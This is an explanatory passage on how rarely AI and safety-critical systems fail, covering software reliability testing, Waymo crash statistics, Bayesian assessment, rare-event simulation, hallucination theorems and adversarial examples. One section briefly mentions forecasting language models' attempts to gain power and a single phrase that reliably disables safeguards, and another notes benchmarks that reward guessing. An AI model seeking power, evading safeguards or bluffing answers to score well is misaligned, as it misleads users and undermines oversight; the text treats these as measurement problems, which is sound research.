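They found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A flight-control computer can't be tested faster in this way, because it handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This would often be the slowest step in testing an AI system that gives medical advice.

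In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguished building a sufficiently reliable system from demonstrating its reliability. They thought engineers could meet the reliability requirements for the most critical software more often than they could show that they had met them. An aircraft's software may well meet the one-in-a-billion target even if no one can show this by testing.

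They also pointed out that someone who knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run for another *n* without failing. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving *m* more hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*. For a 99.9% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, the system would already have to have run for almost a million hours without failing.

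### How many miles self-driving cars would need

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

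Kalra and Paddock called this a lower bound because a real fleet will eventually be involved in a death. They also calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how many it would need to show that it was better than human drivers if its failure rate was 20% lower than theirs.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
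|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a fleet 20% better than human drivers is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because precision depends on the number of deaths, not on the number of miles. With *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. Reducing it to 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row also requires that a fleet which really is 20% better have an 80% chance of passing the test. A fleet only 5% better would need 215 billion miles.

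These larger figures rely on the bell curve, an approximation that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when there are few crashes. The problem hardly affects the 11 billion miles, since about 100 deaths would occur over that distance, but it matters for a much safer fleet. For a fleet with a death rate 90% below the human one, the RAND formula gives about 70 million miles. That must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives a test of 435 million miles with at most one death, which a fleet that safe would have a better than 90% chance of passing.

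So a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers must drive billions of miles to show it, while a fleet ten times safer must drive hundreds of millions. Hundreds of millions is now realistic for a large operator. At Waymo's 2025 pace of two million miles a week, 275 million miles take a little over two and a half years. But Waymo drives those miles on public roads with passengers and pedestrians, and Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that developers cannot collect this evidence before they release the cars.

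### What Waymo's miles show about injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock said was needed. Waymo published the figure on September 24, and it was still the company's latest in late November.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

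| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

These include crashes that other people caused. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes the company had reported in Los Angeles County by early October.

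Chance cannot explain the difference in injuries. Waymo had only three serious-injury crashes, which gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the underlying number. Even the top of that range is 85% below the human benchmark of 58. If that benchmark is roughly right, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been.

An independent study also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and the rate of injury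 crashes was 81% lower. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that the driverless car was rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo itself reports a rate of injury crashes in San Francisco 90% lower than the human rate. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both may be correct, but each alone would give readers a very different impression of the cars.

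### Why the record says less about deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's record. Waymo's cars were involved in two known fatal crashes in that period. With none, the record would have come very close to passing the RAND test. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that in January 2025 a person driving a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco in which a 27-year-old man died and an empty Waymo was hit. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and being thrown into the road. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash, or in a third that killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026 and falls outside the record.

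Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, but the 95% range runs from about 0.09 to 2.7. Its true rate could therefore be less than a tenth of the national rate or more than twice as high. The comparison is also crude, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths, not vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Leaving out crashes that were not Waymo's fault would reduce its count to zero, but a fair comparison would then also have to leave out human drivers who were not at fault.

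Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately, and it includes them in the category of serious injury or worse. The large drop in that category is good indirect evidence about deaths, since most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths. It would be misleading only if the cars had some rare way of failing that killed people without first showing up in less serious crashes, which a record with three serious crashes can't rule out.

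### Which drivers, which roads and which software

The average human driver is a low standard in some respects. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If regulators asked a robotaxi to match sober drivers, the human death rate to beat would fall by up to 41%, and the distance the robotaxi would have to drive without a death would rise from 275 million miles to as much as about 470 million. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard in some of its simulations, but it can't calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

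The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

The injury benchmark also includes an estimate of crashes never reported to the police, which Waymo estimates make up 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would drop from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, which makes that comparison less favorable to its cars.

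Changes in reporting can make trends look better than they are. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may come from a change in the rules. IIHS points out that until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The institute also considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to disclose their mileage. Only Waymo does so voluntarily, which is why the study has no crash rates for its competitors.

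Which roads the cars drive on matters at least as much. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with almost no snow. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes, and incidents without a crash, such as most of the cars' school-bus violations. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who compiles California's robotaxi crashes, told the Los Angeles Times that autonomous vehicles are probably "quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only within the areas where they are allowed to operate today.

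Finally, Waymo drove the 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software. It pools the results because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. But the rule of three assumes that the system doesn't change. A new version can be worse than the last, as when one of Waymo's updates introduced the school-bus defect, and averages over several years could hide this.

The time needed to show that a new software version is no worse than human drivers depends on the kind of harm. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, so the new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take seven weeks at two million miles a week. For deaths, at the national rate, the test would take more than two and a half years, and Waymo would almost certainly have replaced the software by then.

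### Combining test results with earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out what engineers know about a system before the test starts. For example, they may have thoroughly checked a simple backup that brings a car to a safe stop. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities using the test results.

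The difficulty is choosing the prior. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90% confident that the failure rate is below some value, but nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the probabilities that the assessor made up.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. In the paper's example, the assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal of a failure rate no higher than ε, and a lower limit on any real car's failure rate, because tyres and engines sometimes fail too. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car after the test.

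They proved that this least favourable prior puts all the probability on just two failure rates. If no failures occur in *n* miles, it is easy to see which two. A car that meets the goal only just meets it, with a rate of ε. A car that misses the goal has a rate barely above the highest acceptable rate, *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to distinguish from an acceptable one. The confidence that the rate is acceptable is then:

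θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Suppose *p* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and the engineering goal is 100 times lower. The formula gives these distances for 95% confidence.

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

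An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about as many miles as in the RAND calculation, while one who starts at 90% needs a quarter as many. Skipping the other 200 million miles of testing is justified only if the 90% rests on earlier evidence rather than optimism.

Starting from 90%, and with the floor at one death per 10<sup>15</sup> miles, a single death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The ordinary calculation gives 435 million after one death. The increase is so large because the least favourable prior now assumes that a good car would almost never be involved in a death, so the death counts as strong evidence that the car is a bad one. An assessor could shorten the distance needed by justifying a higher floor, for instance from records of fatal tyre failures.

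A prior that is cautious for one claim about software may not be cautious for another, so an assessor cannot use the same prior for every claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the lowest chance that software will get through its next *m* tasks without failing. The prior that gives this lowest chance differs from the one that gives the worst answer about the failure rate.

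They also cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the results. This matters for fleets such as Waymo's because cars with the same software can fail together. Miles driven by 3,000 identical cars may therefore provide less information than the total mileage suggests.

A car's safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors can end up with too much confidence in the monitor even when they try to use such logs cautiously.

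### When the software changes

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to new software versions and new environments. The assessor has to state beliefs about the failure rates before and after the change, and about how the two are related. Miles driven before the change are of little use for judging safety afterwards unless there is good evidence that the change made nothing worse.

Confidence in a system's safety can fall quickly as the system is updated. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version was acceptable and 90% confident that the update did not make it worse. The confidence that both are true could be as low as 85%, because the 5% and 10% doubts may not overlap. After another update of the same kind, it could be as low as 75%. To restore the lost confidence, the assessor needs new test miles or stronger evidence about each update.

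The more often developers retrain an AI system, the sooner its test record goes out of date, and an update that fixes one failure may introduce another. Developers can reduce this problem by leaving the backup system unchanged, so that at least its test record keeps growing.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Safety is harder to measure in safer systems because they produce fewer failures. A fleet that becomes ten times safer has to drive ten times as far to produce the 96 events needed for a 20% margin of error. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named this problem in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). It affects training as well as testing, because nearly all the data a car collects come from uneventful driving and contain little information about crashes.

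Simulation can produce more miles, and Waymo had already simulated more than ten billion by 2020, against 20 million on the road. But a simulator that copies ordinary traffic spends most of its time on ordinary traffic. Importance sampling avoids the waste by making dangerous situations more common than they really are and then correcting for it. Each simulated event receives a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the simulation

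Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and a self-driving car crashes in 1% of those cases and in no others. The true rate is one crash per ten million encounters, so observing 96 crashes would take 960 million ordinary encounters. If the simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous, it takes only 19,200. Each crash is then weighted by the real frequency of dangerous encounters divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Multiplying 96 by this weight and dividing by 19,200 gives the same rate of one in ten million, from 50,000 times fewer encounters.

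Measured speed-ups vary widely. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), estimated crash probabilities 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. Feng and colleagues, in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and tested a real car on a track with computer-simulated traffic. Speed-ups tend to be larger for rarer events, so these results do not show that one method is thousands of times better than the other.

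The accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator and on the guess about where the danger lies. In the example above, suppose the car also crashes in one of every million encounters that look harmless, perhaps because of a fault in how it recognises yellow vests. The simulation includes only 9,600 harmless-looking encounters, so there is a 99% chance that it would show no such crash. The estimate would then look precise even though the true crash rate was 11 times as high. Importance sampling is much faster than driving at measuring the dangers that engineers have thought of, but it can make other dangers harder to find.

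Simulating real crashes can partly test whether a system is safe enough. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers in each simulation with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some of the best evidence so far that the cars would prevent deaths, though past human crashes can't include the new kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

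### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers can run far more tests on language models than on cars. Three million requests are affordable, and if none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure per million requests. But to support the claim that a service answering a billion requests a day fails less than once a day, testers would need three billion requests without a failure, and they would have to judge every answer.

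Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), looked for a way to learn more from a smaller test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a safe answer can occasionally get a dangerous one. They therefore estimated the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for making a dangerous chemical would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but with these estimates researchers can tell that it is riskier than a request with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

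Their forecast uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The researchers took the highest probabilities in their test set and fitted a straight line to them after a double-logarithmic transformation. If *p*<sub>max</sub> is the highest probability expected among *n* requests, the line has the form:

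log(−log *p*<sub>max</sub>) = *b* − *a* log *n*

The constants *a* and *b* come from the test. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved while the number of requests has grown tenfold. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will have a probability of 1%, and the riskiest of a million will have a probability of 10%. A developer could predict these probabilities from a test in which the model never produced the behaviour.

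The forecasts worked for a range of behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and a model's attempts to gain power, at up to 1,000 times the number of requests in the test. This is a large improvement on counting failures, but a test of 10,000 requests would still only support forecasts for up to ten million requests, which a popular service receives in minutes.

The method also assumes that real requests come from the same mix as the test requests, and that the riskiest ones continue the pattern of the rest. Users trying to make a model misbehave will break the first assumption, because they keep changing their requests until something works. A single phrase that reliably disables a model's safeguards would break the second. If no test request resembled that phrase, the fitted line would not reflect the risk.

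## Must a system that learns from data make errors?

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a system fails, but for most AI systems it cannot show that the system will never fail. Some researchers have proved mathematically that whole classes of learning systems must make errors, however carefully their developers build them. Each proof applies only to real systems that meet its assumptions.

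### When the same input has different correct answers

The simplest unavoidable errors come from missing information. Suppose a car's software has to predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. Among pedestrians who look exactly alike to its sensors, 30% step out and 70% wait. The best it can do is to predict "wait" every time, which is wrong 30% of the time. In general, if P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct answer to input *x*, no predictor can have an error rate below:

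1 − (average over all inputs *x* of the largest P(*y* | *x*))

Statisticians call the lowest error rate possible with a given input the Bayes error. More training data cannot reduce it, but a more informative input can, such as a camera that shows which way a pedestrian is looking.

Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two words before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", but such a model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model uses the whole sentence, so it can avoid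 this error.

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. A person may ask about phones and mean landlines, while the model answers about mobile phones. The model could avoid this error by asking which kind the person meant. Similarly, a car that cannot predict whether a pedestrian will step out can slow down, which is safe in either case. The Bayes error applies to any person or system that has to predict from incomplete information. But it limits only how accurate predictions can be, and a system can often choose an action that does no harm even if its prediction is wrong.

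### Facts that appear only once in training

Language models also make up facts when the question is clear. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that some models must do this even if all their training data is true.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. She can be calibrated without being skilled, for example by always forecasting the yearly average. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it produces with a certain probability appear in real text about that often.

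The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday. New facts of this kind keep appearing in real text, so a calibrated model must give statements it has never seen about the same total probability as new facts have in real text. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and each true one has a great many plausible false alternatives, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of new facts in future text is about equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The model must therefore hallucinate at roughly that rate.

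Birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions, and their version shows how rough the "about" is. With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of those examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. Suppose the training data state 100 million birthdays, 20 million of them only once, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 18%. With only a million birthdays, the minimum drops below 8%, because chance plays a larger part in smaller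 samples. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. With 100 million birthdays, one of their algorithms would have an error rate of no more than about 20.1%.

The theorem does not explain every hallucination. Models rarely get national capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, because these appear many times in the training data. References to books and articles usually appear several times as well, and arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about references or arithmetic. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have paid a $5,000 fine for citing court cases that did not exist. These errors must have other causes, such as a model having too little capacity to store every title, and better designs might remove them.

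### Why writing is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for errors. They proved that a model that is bad at judging whether a given statement is valid, which seems the easier task, must also be bad at writing valid statements.

To set up the judging task, they divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. A judge receives a text that is equally likely to be a valid one from the training distribution or a randomly chosen error, and has to say which it is. Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every text a probability. It accepts a text if that probability is above a cut-off of one divided by the number of possible errors. The result is:

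err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the model contains an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of texts that the model misjudges, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of possible errors. It is tiny for most facts, since there are far more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is again a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability of the accepted texts under the model with their total probability in the training distribution.

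The proof considers the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above the cut-off, and the cut-off is at least twice the text's share of the judging task. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors. If the model rejects valid texts, those texts are still part of the training distribution. A calibrated model must give all the texts it rejects, valid and false together, the same total probability as they have in that distribution. The valid ones can account for very little of this total, because each is below the cut-off and there are few of them, so the rest goes to errors.

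In the birthday example, if 20% of valid statements concern people the model has never encountered, the model will tend to reject all of those statements. Valid statements make up half of the judging task, so it misjudges 10% of the total. Doubling that gives 20%, the same answer as before.

The inequality also covers errors that a better model would avoid. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models read text in chunks, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes it hard for them to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D, though reasoning could not have revealed an unpublished birthday.

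These theorems apply most directly to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Base models tend to be calibrated because training rewards better predictions. If a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability in total, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions. Chatbots have had further training, which can change their calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

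### Declining to answer

The researchers who proved these theorems reject the conclusion that language models must always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem still holds for this system but doesn't imply that it must make errors, because the system is badly calibrated. It says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text.

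Such a system would also be nearly useless, so abstention has to be judged by how many good answers it costs. On most tests, a model that abstains simply loses marks. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

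| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −51 and the other model −4. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer containing a hallucination. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

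A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from giving it. This is positive only if:

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. Test designers can therefore set the penalty according to the harm a wrong answer would do. For example, a wrong answer about a lift's weight limit should lose more points than one about what an acronym stands for.

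Kalai and colleagues measured how much models lose by abstaining, using four leading models from late 2025 and the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong | No answer |
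|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed between about two and four wrong answers for every right answer it removed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is true of most medical questions, but perhaps not of a pub quiz. The check also missed many wrong answers, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

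The researchers then stated the penalty for an error in each question. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but they were still too confident and did not abstain often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but some searches find nothing, and the model then has the same incentive to guess. Some questions have no available answer. Abstaining can prevent errors in any system that can decline and can detect when it is likely to be wrong. This helps a self-driving car on a freeway less, because the car cannot simply stop responding, and even pulling over carries some risk.

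### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that for any language model, whatever its design or training data, there is some way of assigning correct answers to questions under which the model gets infinitely many wrong. Journalists have cited the result as evidence that hallucinations cannot be stopped.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It begins with a list of models, *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a list of all possible questions, *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. The correct answer to *s*<sub>0</sub> is anything other than *h*<sub>0</sub>'s answer. The correct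 answer to *s*<sub>1</sub> differs from the answers of both *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub>, the one to *s*<sub>2</sub> differs from those of the first three models, and so on. Model *h*<sub>5</sub> is therefore wrong about *s*<sub>5</sub> and every later question. A model at different stages of its training counts as several models on the list, so more training does not prevent these errors.

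The proof defines the "correct" answers so that they differ from the models' outputs. It shows that each model makes infinitely many errors in some imaginary world, but not that it does so in the real one. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. This step is weak, because a medical chatbot doesn't need to be right in every imaginable world.

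Xu and colleagues also identify real tasks that are too hard for any practical model, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 100 there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings, too many for any computer or person to list. A model could decline the task, and they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, such as from a database or search engine. Most current chatbots can use such tools.

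The theorem also does not determine how often the errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model makes infinitely many errors for some set of correct answers, but prove that the total probability of these errors can be made as close to zero as anyone likes. This is possible because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than 20 words, but only about one question in a million is that long. A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would fail on about one question in a million.

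The proof uses a system that memorises every question and answer in its training data. It repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question people are likely to ask. But the amount of data needed is impractically large. There are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 characters made up of letters and spaces, and the number grows exponentially with length. The training answers must also be correct, and future questions must come from the same mix as the training questions.

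Suzuki and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about language, every learning method needs exponentially more data as inputs get longer. Real language models need far less because language has patterns, which let a model answer questions it has never seen. The theorem by Xu and colleagues covers any program that always answers, but it rules out only a program that is right in every possible world. The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues shows that this limit does not prevent a very low failure rate, but not that developers can achieve one with the data they have. Neither theorem describes how well real models use the patterns in language, so a hospital that wants to know whether a model fails rarely enough still has to measure its failure rate.

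### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (May 2026) showed in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to stop base models from hallucinating in the framework that Kalai and Vempala used. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A model that only repeats its training data has an innovation rate of zero, and it cannot hallucinate if those data are true. Any model with a rate above zero very probably hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

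The argument is that a model can spread its probability over many new statements or concentrate it on a few. If the model spreads it widely, most goes to falsehoods, because true statements are rare. If the model picks only a few statements, they are almost certainly false, because it can't tell which ones are true. Suppose at most one in a million unseen statements is true. Then, with 99% probability, hallucinations make up at least 99.99% of the model's innovation rate, which is how often it produces new statements. This figure does not depend on the amount of training data, so more data alone will not help a model that keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

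The theorem depends on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This may be reasonable for statements about what a stranger ate for lunch, but it is false for arithmetic and anything else that a model can work out. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down before. AI systems have also recently produced new mathematical proofs that passed computer checks, which would be almost impossible if new statements were as unreliable as the theorem assumes.

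Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models that choose each word based on the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked people and four language models whether the resulting texts could be reviews. The more new text a model produced, the more often the judges said no. But the test measured whether the text made sense as a review, not whether it was true, and such simple models produce a lot of nonsense. The theorem covers systems that produce new, arbitrary facts without any way of checking them. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucinations even if the model continues to innovate.

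### Errors that an attacker can find

The theorems so far concern ordinary inputs. Others concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause an error. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon by changing the photograph's pixels too little for a person to notice. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that under certain conditions no classifier can be immune to such attacks.

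The argument is geometric. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose, for simplicity, that pictures are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in that space, and that a classifier gets 99% of them right. In so many dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to any region that covers even a small part of it. Wherever the 1% of errors are, at least half of all pictures lie within about 0.04 of one, and 99% lie within about 0.08. Two pictures chosen at random are about 1.4 apart. An attacker could therefore cause an error by changing almost any picture only slightly, even though errors are rare.

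Photographs of cats occupy a minute part of the space of possible pictures, and most combinations of pixels look like static. Shafahi and colleagues allowed for some unevenness in how the data are spread, but their guarantee weakens as the data become more concentrated, and for photographs it may guarantee nothing. Researchers have since found that in several standard collections, the differences between pictures of different kinds of object are much larger than the changes attackers typically make, so a classifier could get both the original and the altered pictures right.

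Building a classifier that altered pictures can't fool has proved difficult. Developers can train a classifier on altered pictures, and for some classifiers they can prove that no change below a certain size will affect the answer for a given picture. Both methods usually make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, and they protect only against the kinds of change that the developers chose. An attacker can also make a larger change, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

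The theorem covers classifiers whose data are spread thinly through a space with many dimensions, so it probably does not apply to most photographs. It does not directly cover language models either, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Language models have a similar weakness, but Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions showed that its extent varies greatly between models.

A low probability of error is also less reassuring when someone may attack the system, because an attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can send it as often as they like, however rare it would be in ordinary use.

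## Can mathematical proof rule failures out?

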